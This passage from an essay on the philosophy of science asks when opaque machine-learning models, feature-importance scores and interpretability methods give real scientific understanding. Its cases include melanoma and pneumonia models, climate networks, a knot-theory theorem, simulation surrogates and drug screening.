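A network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs is just as opaque. But dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which made up most of its training images. At the other extreme, a network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time, and which of two women 83 per cent. Its developers took this to support the theory that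 hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

The three networks are equally opaque, but Sullivan thinks they provide very different amounts of understanding. She attributes this difference to the amount and quality of the linking evidence.

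### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that a model needs evidence linking it to the phenomenon, but they deny that scientists already understand neural networks well enough to explain phenomena with them. They point out that the three cases cannot settle this. An agronomist who gives three fields different amounts of fertiliser and the same amount of water may learn that fertiliser matters, but she can't conclude that water doesn't matter.

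They also reject the comparison with factorials. Someone who doesn't know how a computer calculates $7!$ still knows which function it calculates, and one line defines that function for every whole number. Nobody has such a definition for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each image is only 28 by 28 pixels and every pixel is black or white, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$, and people have labelled only some tens of thousands. A network's rule also emerges from training, unlike the rule Schelling chose for moving his coins.

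They argue that saliency maps do not fill this gap. Each map shows how small changes to one image would affect the output, which reveals little about other images. Some popular methods also failed a basic test, which requires the maps to change when researchers scramble the network's weights or training data.

The answer depends largely on what "understanding" means. Räz and Beisbart agree that opaque networks can provide understanding if it means knowing more about a subject and the connections within it, or having useful hints for research. On the accounts they consider, understanding why something happens requires more, because one must come close to a correct explanation. Deep patient showed that many diseases can be predicted from past records, but this doesn't identify even a possible cause of any disease.

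Those who say scientists must understand the network itself argue mainly that nobody fully understands why neural networks do well on new data. In one experiment, researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, and the networks learned them anyway. Networks can therefore memorise their training data, yet with the correct labels they learn something that also works on new images. A scientist who doesn't know what a network has learned can't rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia model did when it rated asthmatics as low-risk.

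Sullivan could call this link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses and how it combines them means understanding the network, so the two problems cannot be separated. They hope for theorems that limit how badly a network can do on new data, because a network with such a guarantee would probably not rely on misleading correlations. The farm's formula suggests otherwise. It is provably the best predictor of yield for new fields of the same kind, yet it relies on delivered grain. A guarantee would rule this out only if it also covered fields where someone had interfered with the deliveries.

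The pneumonia project partly supports both sides. The researchers found the asthma pattern by reading the model, but they had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to understand what the pattern meant.

### When more is at stake

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, later gave transparency a larger role. She argues that the higher the stakes, the more what-if questions people must be able to answer to count as understanding something. A reader needs to know very little about why a news site recommended an article, but someone who uses a similar system to choose a doctor needs to know much more about how it works.

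Scientists also need more evidence about the link when the stakes are higher. The pneumonia researchers had assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients could have died if that assumption was wrong, so Sullivan would require strong evidence before anyone accepted the model as an account of the risks.

This is sensible advice about when to rely on a model, but it is less obvious that stakes affect understanding itself. In one of Sullivan's examples, Zoe urgently needs a flat and has reason to fear discrimination, while Thijs is in no hurry and unaware of that risk. Sullivan holds that Zoe must know more than Thijs to understand a website's recommendations. One could reply that if both can answer the same questions, they understand the website equally well, and Zoe just has better reasons to ask for more.

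### Toy models and phenomenological models

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that a network can tell scientists something about the world even if it does not describe a possible cause, because it functions like a toy model, an extremely simple and unrealistic model such as Schelling's. Neural networks are complex, but they are also unrealistic, because their developers distort reality at every stage. For the melanoma network, they shrank the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels. The most basic kind of network treats its inputs as independent, although in medical records one input often affects another.

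Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen, who holds that a model can represent something without resembling it, as long as there is a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the world. For example, a photograph with inverted colours conveys as much about a face as the original if the viewer knows they are inverted. With a neural network, scientists need to translate twice. A method such as SHAP turns the weights into a list of features, and a second key turns the list into a claim about the phenomenon, perhaps that certain differences in pigment can indicate melanoma. Sullivan admits that scientists may not know the second key, and that opacity may start to matter here.

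That admission matters because finding the key may take as much knowledge as explaining the phenomenon directly. It would on the farm, where delivered grain has the highest score.

*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) argues that the analogy with toy models makes machine learning look more explanatory than it is. Schelling proposed a mechanism but had no data to show that it operates in real cities. The developers of deep patient had plenty of data, and their network found dependencies in it that help to predict disease, but they did not know what produces those dependencies. Jensen calls this gap *mechanism uncertainty* and compares machine-learning models with phenomenological models, such as the formulas for dark matter halos, which have empirical support but leave the underlying mechanism open.

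*Machine learning and theory ladenness a phenomenological account* (2026) also compares the two kinds of model and argues that people who build machine-learning models can mostly ignore the theories of the field in question. Sullivan's cases support this, because roughly the same method was used for both moles and faces.

Jensen's comparison fits deep patient better. Schelling proposed a cause with his model, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities. A doctor who wants to explain a pattern found by deep patient must first think of mechanisms that could produce it, and several may fit equally well. Link uncertainty also remains, because the pattern may reflect how one group of hospitals orders tests and keeps records, in which case there is no biological mechanism to find.

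### Accurate models with faithful explanations

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that researchers are not justified in treating an explanation of a model as an insight into the phenomenon just because the model predicts accurately and the explanation describes it correctly, even if both do so perfectly. Many researchers would treat it as one. They can compare predictions with outcomes to test whether the model gets the right answers, and compare the explanation with the model to test whether it correctly describes how the model gets them. Neither comparison tests whether the phenomenon works the way the model does.

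The two farms show that they are right. The best predictor has the same correct explanation on both farms, yet fertiliser raises yields on only one. Chen and colleagues' simulated fluid comes close to a practical example, because the sensitivities were correct for the networks but mostly wrong for the fluid.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable to post-hoc explanations. It argues that all scientific models simplify, and that an explanation that is only roughly true of a neural network can still provide insight if its users know where it is inaccurate and validate it. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects such explanations for being approximate, but not to Oh and Jin, whose objection would apply even to an exact explanation. They do accept these explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that independent evidence supports them.

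### Components with known jobs

SHAP and saliency maps relate a network's inputs to its outputs without showing what the parts in between do. Climate scientists have long tried to work out what each part of their physics-based models contributes, although nobody can follow a whole model. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend the same approach for neural networks. They distinguish knowing that a model passed a test, knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, and *component-level understanding*, or knowing which part of a model causes a particular success or error.

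A 1995 study shows how this works in physics-based models. Several models of the atmosphere implied that the ocean in the Southern Hemisphere carries heat northward, when it should carry heat southward. The researchers suspected the part of each model that represents clouds, because the simulated effect of clouds on radiation varied widely between models. When they replaced that part's output with observations and recalculated, the implied heat transport was southward.

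Designers can build such parts into neural networks. Beucler and colleagues trained three networks to imitate how a detailed simulation handles convection, the rising and sinking of air. They left one network unconstrained, penalised another during training for violating conservation laws, and gave the last one layers that made violations impossible. For example, a layer can set one output to whatever value makes the energy balance.

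The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but the other two beat it in a climate 4 degrees warmer. On a measure of how badly a network broke the conservation laws, the unconstrained network scored about 460 in the training climate and about 300,000 in the warmer one. The network with the special layers scored nearly zero in both.

O'Loughlin and colleagues can therefore say which part of that network keeps its predictions physically consistent. But this does not explain how convection works. The researchers already knew that the atmosphere conserves energy and built that knowledge into the network. Because the network learned from a simulation, they would need observations to show that the rest of its calculations apply to the real atmosphere.

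A similar case is a weather network that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the problem to a component called a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. It treated the globe as a flat map whose opposite edges join up, which is wrong at the poles. When the developers switched to waves designed for a sphere, the network's forecasts stayed stable for up to a year. They learned something useful about their network, but not about the Earth, because they already knew it was round.

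Scientists can also learn about the climate by working on a component that represents a real process. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce global warming. Modellers then improved the components for the lowest part of the atmosphere, for instance by including how cloud tops stir the air as they lose heat. Partly as a result, the panel stated with high confidence in 2021 that changes in clouds would add to the warming. Scientists can compare a component like this with measurements of real clouds, which they can't do with a network layer whose function nobody knows.

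Even in physics-based models, the parts interact so much that some behaviour cannot be attributed to any single part. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of how much a whole climate model warms in response to carbon dioxide.

### Causal claims about a network's parts

In most neural networks, no one knows in advance what each part will do, so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to discover what the parts of a trained network do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the resulting explanations to be about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace its causal steps without gaps, and be falsifiable.

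An explanation that predicts the right outputs can still get the steps wrong. One program might calculate $4!$ by multiplying upwards from 1, which gives 1, 2, 6 and 24. Another might multiply downwards from 4, which gives 4, 12, 24 and 24. The definition of a factorial predicts the output of both programs, but an explanation of either one must also get the intermediate numbers right.

Researchers can read and change any number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which most scientists cannot do with what they study. Yet many findings about networks do not hold up on new inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, attribute this largely to claims that go beyond the evidence. For example, researchers may study a language model that refuses harmful requests. If they can predict refusals from the model's activations,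 the numbers that one layer passes to the next, they have found a correlation. If they overwrite the activations and refusals become more common, they have found the average effect of an intervention on the prompts they tried. They still do not know whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request that it answered if its activations had been different.

They also have not found *the* mechanism of refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever internal signal A or B is on. Switching on A is sufficient to make it refuse, but A is not necessary, because the model still refuses when A is off and B is on.

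Another common method, the sparse autoencoder, describes activations as combinations of a few active features. Researchers hope people will recognise each feature as a concept. But many different sets of features can reproduce the activations about equally well, and researchers need suitable variation in the data to narrow them down. For example, if the mood of a text always changes along with its topic, they can't tell whether a feature represents mood or topic.

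In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they made and which rival explanations remain. Some researchers prefer to judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success carries over to other settings only if it rules out explanations that would work on the chosen task but fail elsewhere.

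A claim that generalises in this sense holds for new inputs to the same network, but it is still about the network. Even a complete mechanistic account of the farm's predictor would only confirm that the predictor relies on delivered grain, which has no effect on the harvest.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they have only a secondary interest in the subject a network is used for. They believe that networks succeed on new data by learning structure that the data inherit from the world, which is a good reason for a scientist to look inside. But medical data also inherit structure from hospital admission policies. If a biologist found an internal variable that seemed to stand for inflammation, she would first have to check it against measurements of inflammation in patients. Then she would need evidence that reducing inflammation in patients has the same effect as reducing the variable in the network.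 She might also find nothing she recognises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn, and the transformer that predicted orbits well seems to have done so without using the law of gravity.

Chess is an encouraging case. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that grandmasters can improve by learning concepts that researchers have extracted from a chess-playing network. Because the network and the grandmasters play by the same rules, the players can test a concept by trying it on the board, which is a quicker test than most sciences have.

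### Equations learned from data

Scientists can avoid opaque models altogether by having a computer search for an equation short enough to read. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) reviews such methods in the physical sciences. In symbolic regression, a program tries many combinations of variables and mathematical operations and keeps formulas that are both accurate and short. In sparse regression, the program starts with a list of candidate terms and drops those not needed to fit the data.

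Imagine that someone measures a cup of tea as it cools in a kitchen. At 80 degrees Celsius the tea is losing 6 degrees a minute, at 60 degrees it is losing 4, and at 40 degrees it is losing 2. She gives a sparse regression program three candidate terms for the rate of change: a constant, the temperature $T$ and its square. The program finds that it doesn't need the square and returns

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 2 - 0.1\,T.$$

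The equation fits every measurement, and it correctly implies that the tea will stop cooling at 20 degrees, the temperature of the kitchen. She then puts the cup in a fridge at 5 degrees. By Newton's law of cooling, the rate of change is $-0.1(T - R)$, where $R$ is the temperature of the surroundings. If the tea is at 60 degrees, it loses 5.5 degrees a minute, but the learned equation still predicts 4. The constant 2 in that equation was 0.1 times the temperature of the kitchen, but she could not have learned this from the data because the kitchen stayed at 20 degrees throughout.

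She fully understands how the equation computes its answer, so studying it longer would not help. She needs measurements from places with different temperatures, and she has to think of recording those temperatures. The equation is not opaque, but the uncertainty about the link remains, which is consistent with Sullivan's argument. Camps-Valls and colleagues likewise say that scientists who don't know the causal chain can't predict the consequences of their actions, and they review methods for finding both causes and equations.

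They also note that experiments are often impossible, for practical or ethical reasons. Astronomers faced this problem with an equation that Johannes Kepler found by studying the planets. If $P$ is a planet's orbital period in years and $a$ is its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, then $P^2 = a^3$. Newton's theory gives, very nearly,

$$P^2 = \frac{a^3}{M},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the central body in multiples of the sun's mass. Kepler's equation has no $M$ because all the planets orbit the same sun. Nobody can change the sun's mass to see what happens, but astronomers can watch the moons of Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of that mass. A moon of Jupiter takes about 32 times as long to complete an orbit as a planet would at the same distance from the sun.

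## When is it enough to know which features matter?

Researchers often want only to describe a pattern, decide what to test next or save computing time, and they may not need a causal account to do so. For example, an astronomer can use Kepler's equation to calculate how long a newly discovered asteroid takes to circle the sun, even though the equation fails for the moons of Jupiter.

### What a whole network represents

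*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes the most careful case for learning about the world from a purely predictive model. It concedes at the start that the parts of a neural network generally don't stand for anything, whereas each part of a traditional scientific model usually does, as $m$ stands for a planet's mass in Newton's law. In one image network, for example, the same unit responds to bees, cats' heads and car bodies.

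A network as a whole can still represent something. If it predicts well, it approximates the conditional expectation, which is the average target among cases with the same features. This average is a property of the population rather than the network. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientists can use the network to answer questions about how the target is distributed given the features, even if nobody knows what any individual weight means.

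They illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. Her data are real and come from two Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line that predicts the maths grade as

$$10.46 + 0.77x,$$

where $x$ is the pupil's grade in Portuguese minus the average of 12.55. Both numbers mean something. A pupil with an average grade in Portuguese has a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in maths (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). On new pupils the line has a mean squared error of 16.0, so it is typically off by about 4 points.

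Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features, which include absences, study time and the parents' education. The squared error falls to 8.9, which corresponds to an error of about 3 points. Some of this improvement may come from the extra features rather than the network, because the line used only one feature. But no weight in the network corresponds to the 0.77, so she needs another way to answer her question.

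Freiesleben and colleagues take her through five steps. First, she states the question mathematically. If $Y$ is the maths grade and $X_p$ the Portuguese grade, she wants to know $E[Y \mid X_p]$, the average maths grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

Second, she checks whether a perfect predictor could answer it. Such a predictor, $m(X)$, gives the average maths grade for each full combination of features, so she has to average over the features she didn't ask about:

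$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,].$$

Suppose half the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese often miss school and have a predicted maths grade of 9, while the other half have a predicted grade of 12. The answer for a 12 in Portuguese is then the average, 10.5. The third step is to apply the same averaging to her imperfect network, which gives a curve called a conditional partial dependence plot. Because the averaging is continuous, a nearly perfect network gives a nearly correct curve.

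Fourth, she estimates the curve from the pupils she has. Few pupils have very low or very high grades, so she adds six copies of each pupil's record with the Portuguese grade raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 3 points. She justifies this with her background knowledge that performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently.

Finally, she estimates how far she can trust the curve, because her network differs from the perfect predictor and she has averaged over a limited number of pupils. She retrains the network and resamples the data, and finds that she can be confident in the curve only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, and that most of the uncertainty comes from the network. Her confidence intervals still assume that networks trained on many different samples would be right on average, which nobody can test.

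Laura could have averaged the real maths grades of the pupils who got each Portuguese grade, without using a network. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that her problem may not require machine learning. They recommend it when features are easy to collect but the target is expensive to measure or only becomes known later. For example, if thousands of other pupils had not yet taken maths, the network could predict their maths grades.

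On the farm, averaging the predictions recovers the effect of fertiliser, which had an importance score of zero. In fields with fertiliser $x$, leaf nitrogen averages $2x$ and delivered grain averages $6x$, so the average prediction is $1.5 \times 2x + 0.5 \times 6x = 6x$. The slope of this curve, 6, equals fertiliser's total effect on yield. The same procedure gives delivered grain a slope of 0.98, although changing the deliveries would not change the yield. Both slopes describe associations correctly, but the farmer needs the causal graph to know that only fertiliser's slope is also an effect.

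### Why Laura can't recommend tutoring

A headteacher might ask Laura whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise maths grades. A parent might ask whether a particular child, who grew up speaking another language, would have done better in maths with earlier tutoring. Freiesleben and colleagues say that a predictive model cannot generally answer either question.

To see why, suppose that hours of study, $H$, raise both grades and that neither grade affects the other:

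$$P = H + U_P, \qquad M = H + U_M.$$

$P$ is the Portuguese grade and $M$ is the maths grade. Each variable is measured from its average, and $H$ and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Pupils who score one point higher in Portuguese score half a point higher in maths on average, so the conditional plot correctly rises by 0.5 per point. But tutoring that raised only the Portuguese grade would not change the maths grade.

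An ordinary partial dependence plot gives a different curve because it varies the Portuguese grade but draws hours of study from the whole population, whatever the grade. The best predictor here is $H$ alone, so this plot is flat, which correctly shows that tutoring has no effect. Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the few cases where a predictive model can help with a causal question. It works because the table contains the confounder, hours of study. If nobody had recorded it, the ordinary plot would rise as well, and Laura could not tell from the plot that anything was missing.

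Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for examining a model, which helps with the earlier dispute about marginal and conditional Shapley values. An auditor checks the model itself and may want to know how it treats a combination of features that no real pupil has, so the marginal variant suits the auditor. A scientist who wants to learn about pupils should use only realistic combinations. They recommend conditional versions to the scientist, but only for questions about association.

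Such questions include how much worse the predictions would be without a certain feature, and under what realistic conditions one would expect a certain grade. The answers can be useful on their own. For example, a school that wants to offer extra maths lessons to the pupils most likely to need them can use Portuguese grades to predict who will struggle, without knowing why Portuguese and maths grades are correlated.

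### Leads for experiments

Scientists can also use feature scores to decide what to investigate. Zednik and Boelsen (2020) argue in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanation tools can reveal unnoticed regularities and suggest where to start an inquiry. They agree that SHAP does not show whether a regularity is causal. They are more hopeful about counterfactual tools, which search for a change to the inputs that would change the prediction.

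In their hypothetical example, researchers apply such a tool to deep patient, the network that predicts disease from medical records. For an overweight patient, the tool shows that the predicted risk of type 2 diabetes would be lower if the patient both lost weight and did not have sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The researchers might then run experiments to test whether excess weight leads to diabetes mainly in people who also have sleep apnoea.

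Zednik and Boelsen call such causal inferences insecure because scientific models can be false. But the farm's model would mislead even though it is the best possible predictor. If the farmer asked for a yield one unit higher, a tool that changed one input at a time could suggest two thirds of a unit more leaf nitrogen or two units more delivered grain, but it would never suggest changing the fertiliser. Counterfactual tools can therefore miss the same causes as importance scores, and a scientist who uses either for exploration should add candidate causes of her own.

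*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes exploration as a cycle in which researchers interpret a model, form a hypothesis, test it on the phenomenon and use the result to improve their interpretation. Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) have now published its main example, a study of diabetes, as *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*. They collected tissue from 100 living people, 35 of them with type 2 diabetes, who had had surgery to remove part or all of the pancreas because of various disorders. They stained thin slices so that different kinds of cell stood out, and trained networks to recognise which donors had diabetes, which pathologists can't do with much certainty.

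The best network used stains for nerve fibres and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, alpha and delta cells. Klein and colleagues tested it on 25 donors they had held back. It scored 0.956, where 1 means that every donor with diabetes gets a higher predicted risk than every donor without it, and 0.5 is chance.

The researchers then used attribution methods to highlight the regions that most influenced the networks' predictions. They write that these methods show which regions are important but "do not show why they are important". So they identified the tissue in the highlighted regions, measured it in the slides and analysed the measurements together with the donors' clinical data. Donors with diabetes had larger clusters of fat cells and smaller islets, the groups of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The distance between islets and fat cells also differed.

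The measurements were necessary because the highlighting gave conflicting hints about fat. With one staining method, the networks gave more weight to fat cells in donors without diabetes. With another, they gave more weight to the fat stain in donors with diabetes.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, reports that the islets of people with diabetes lay closer to fat cells, which suggests that substances released by the fat may disturb the islets. This is a good use of attribution because it led to something biologists could measure and can now investigate. The finding doesn't yet show that fat harms the islets, since diabetes might instead change the fat.

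The same defence includes a second, weaker claim, that the success of the alpha, delta and nerve stains challenges the usual view that diabetes is mainly a failure of beta cells, which make insulin. But the combination that included the beta-cell stain also differed in its other stains, which were for blood vessels and fat. When Klein and colleagues used one stain at a time, the stains for alpha, beta and delta cells each scored 0.842. The defence relies on a single case, an acknowledged limitation, and has no measurable standard for how rough an explanation may be.

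Mengaldo's *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* proposes a similar division of labour, in which interpretability methods show which features a network relies on and scientists work out why those features matter. Experts learn nothing new if the features match what they already believe, but a mismatch gives them something to investigate. In a thought experiment, a network predicts heatwaves in Indochina from recent weather, and meteorologists compare the data it used with the warning signs they know. However, Mengaldo assumes from the start that the network is causal, so whoever applies the proposal must still answer the hardest question, which is whether that assumption holds. A mismatch could equally mean that the network relies on something that predicts the outcome without causing it, as with delivered grain.

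### A theorem about knots

The most impressive case of exploration comes from pure mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches without being cut. One invariant, the *signature*, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural curved shape with a definite volume. Mathematicians knew of hardly any connections between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

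In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the geometry of a knot might determine its signature. They calculated about a dozen geometric invariants for many knots and trained a network to predict the signature from them. The network was right 78 per cent of the time on new knots, compared with 25 per cent for a simple baseline. This meant that a connection probably existed, but nobody knew what it was.

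They next calculated how strongly the network's error, $L$, responded to a small change in each input $x_i$, averaged over all $n$ knots in the dataset:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{knots}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Three numbers stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. The longitude $\lambda$ is the length of a loop that runs along the tube. The meridian $\mu$ describes a loop around the tube and is a complex number, so it counts as two of the three. A new network that used only these three numbers was just as accurate as the first.

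The attribution did not show how the three numbers fit together. The mathematicians worked that out themselves, by combining them into a quantity they called the natural slope:

$$\text{slope} = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

where Re means the real part. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. One knot with 12 crossings, for example, has a slope of $-18.6$ and a signature of $-8$. A linear model with the slope as its only input was right 78 per cent of the time, as accurate as the original network with all its inputs.

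The researchers then conjectured that the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature $\sigma$ is at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but the researchers found counterexamples by building knots of a special kind.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show that twisting a knot can make the gap between its slope and twice its signature as large as one likes while its volume stays below a fixed limit. Giving $q$ full twists to three strands that run side by side in the same direction changes the slope by $-9q$ and twice the signature by $-8q$, apart from a bounded error. After 100 twists the two are about 100 apart.

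They therefore added the *injectivity radius*, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point. They proved that some constant $c$ exists such that every knot with this kind of geometry satisfies

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| < \frac{c \times \text{volume}}{(\text{injectivity radius})^3}.$$

The proof constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge. The right-hand side of the inequality limits how complicated the surface has to be, and the even whole number nearest the natural slope describes how the surface meets the knot. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature from any such surface, as half that whole number plus a correction that is small if the surface is simple. The natural slope must therefore be close to twice the signature.

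The proof, not the attribution, establishes the result, so the theorem would still be true if someone found a mistake in the code that calculated the attribution scores. Attribution reduced a dozen candidates to three, which saved the mathematicians a great deal of searching. But the scores and the millions of examples were just as compatible with the first conjecture, which was wrong.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the case to argue that scientists don't need to understand a network they use only to find an idea, as long as the idea has its own justification. Opacity becomes a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure. This seems right, and it also applies to feature scores. A score can be used as a clue without further support, but it needs independent evidence once somebody publishes it as a fact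 about a disease or a crop.

People defined the slope and did all the deducing, so *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* gives machine learning too much credit when it takes the theorem as proof that machine learning is useful "for deducing exact results in mathematics". The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into eleven steps and finds that machine learning contributed to only two. Because the problem involved a dozen inputs and a fairly simple formula, Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. If so, we learn less about neural networks from this case, but it is still an example of researchers making good use of a list of important features.

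Davis is more impressed by a second result from the same project, about large graphs that arise in the study of symmetry. Attribution drew the mathematicians' attention to a type of edge they had not expected to matter, which led them to a theorem. They also suspected that a stronger statement was true, but still called it a conjecture after checking it on about three million graphs.

Biologists have no equivalent of a proof. A mathematician can prove that a relationship holds for every knot of a certain kind, without worrying about confounders or the effects of interventions. To turn the diabetes finding into an explanation, researchers would have to change the fat around the islets, perhaps in animals, and measure what happens to insulin.

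### Imitating a simulation

Sometimes scientists already have the explanation and only lack time. Suppose a simulation of an epidemic takes an hour to run, and a researcher needs results for a million combinations of infection rate and number of contacts. This would take one computer 114 years. She could instead run the simulation 10,000 times, which takes about four days on 100 computers, and train a network to imitate it. If this *surrogate* takes a thousandth of a second per run, it can go through the million combinations in 17 minutes.

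She doesn't need to know how the surrogate works, because the simulation's equations already describe how the disease spreads. She can also check any prediction that surprises her by running the simulation for that case.

Surrogates have another advantage over models trained on observations. The researcher chooses the inputs for each run, so every run is an intervention on the simulated epidemic. If she chooses them independently and at random, nothing confounds them, and the best predictor gives the effect of changing an input. This is another exception that Freiesleben and colleagues allow, in which the features do not influence each other and all cause the target. Whether the effects also hold in a real epidemic depends on how well the simulation represents one.

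Even here, a surrogate that predicts well can estimate effects poorly, as the tests on the simulated heated fluid showed. Anyone using a surrogate to estimate effects should therefore check some of them against the original simulation.

Freiesleben and colleagues mention a related technique for working backwards from observations. Researchers run a simulation with many different settings and train a network to infer the settings from the results. They then give the network real observations, and it returns a probability for each possible setting. Researchers can interpret the result, for example as a range of plausible infection rates, because the simulation's designers defined what each setting represents.

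### Choosing what to test

Screening requires even less of a model. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 compounds, 100 of which kill a certain bacterium, and can afford to test 200. If she chose at random, she would find about two of the active ones. If she tests a model's 200 top-ranked compounds and they include half of the active ones, she will find 50. She doesn't need feature scores, let alone causes, because testing each compound she picks shows whether it works.

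Association is enough because the chemist is choosing among compounds, not changing them. For the same reason, the amount of grain delivered is an excellent guide for someone who only wants to find the highest-yielding fields.

The ranking can still fail in ways that are hard to notice. A model that learned to recognise relatives of known antibiotics would rank a new kind of antibiotic near the bottom, where nobody would test it. The chemist could check for this by using some of her 200 tests on compounds chosen at random from the rest of the list.

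Her question changes if she sees that the model favours compounds with a certain chemical group and decides to add that group to a compound that lacks it. She is now intervening, and the group may be correlated with activity without causing it. Zednik and Boelsen suggest using counterfactual tools to look for promising new compounds and genetic modifications. Such a tool may well produce good candidates, but a high predicted activity is weaker evidence for these new compounds than for the ones already on the shelf.

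### Immediate and final aims

Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* offers a way to sort these cases, borrowing the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. When a warbler flew south on 25 August, the proximate cause was cold air arriving from the north, and the ultimate causes included the lack of food in winter. Boge applies the distinction to the aims of people who use explanation tools. Their proximate aim is to explain some aspect of a model, but their ultimate aim depends on the setting. Doctors want to save lives, and a court may want to know who is responsible for a decision.

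Boge argues that the ultimate aim of science is to understand phenomena, and that prediction and clean data are proximate aims that contribute to it, perhaps only indirectly. One can use this distinction without settling what the ultimate aim is. Some philosophers would say it is knowledge, and many weather forecasters probably care most about keeping people safe. The chemist achieves her proximate aim when she has a list of active compounds. To find out how one of them kills bacteria, she needs new experiments, however well the screening went.

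Boge also describes two ways to get from one aim to the other. Researchers can learn a new method by studying how the network makes its predictions, or they can build a separate model that matches the predictions and explains the phenomenon. The mathematicians did something like the second when they found that the slope alone was as accurate as the network. Physicists have also tried this by searching for known physical quantities that reproduce a network's decisions. Boge warns that they worked with data they already understood well, and that the task may be much harder with unfamiliar data.

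Researchers can also take predictions at face value and learn from them directly, but Boge expects this to give a weaker kind of understanding. Laura's curve, for example, is a real finding about pupils in two schools, and it would be enough for a school that wants to know who will need help. But a headteacher with money for tutors would need a trial to find out whether tutoring helps.

| Scientific purpose | Example | Role of feature scores | What the conclusion requires |
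|---|---|---|---|
| Predict under unchanged conditions | Which pupils will struggle in maths | Optional | Accuracy on new cases from the same population |
| Screen candidates | Which compounds to test | Optional | A test of every candidate chosen |
| Replace a slow simulation | A fast copy of an epidemic model | Optional | Checks against the simulation, and evidence that the simulation fits the world |
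| Audit a model | Whether a network relies on doctors' decisions to order tests | Central | Scores that are faithful to the model, and knowledge of what it should rely on |
| Describe an association | How maths grades vary with Portuguese grades | Too little alone | A curve based on realistic cases, with its uncertainty |
| Find a hypothesis | Whether fat near the islets plays a part in diabetes | Useful, but they can miss causes | An independent test before anyone accepts it |
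| Establish a mathematical relationship | Slope and signature of a knot | Useful for narrowing the search | A proof |
| Predict the effect of a change | Whether tutoring in Portuguese raises maths grades | Not enough | An experiment, or a justified causal graph and suitable data |
| Explain how the effect comes about | How fertiliser raises yield | Not enough | Evidence for the effect and for each step that leads to it |
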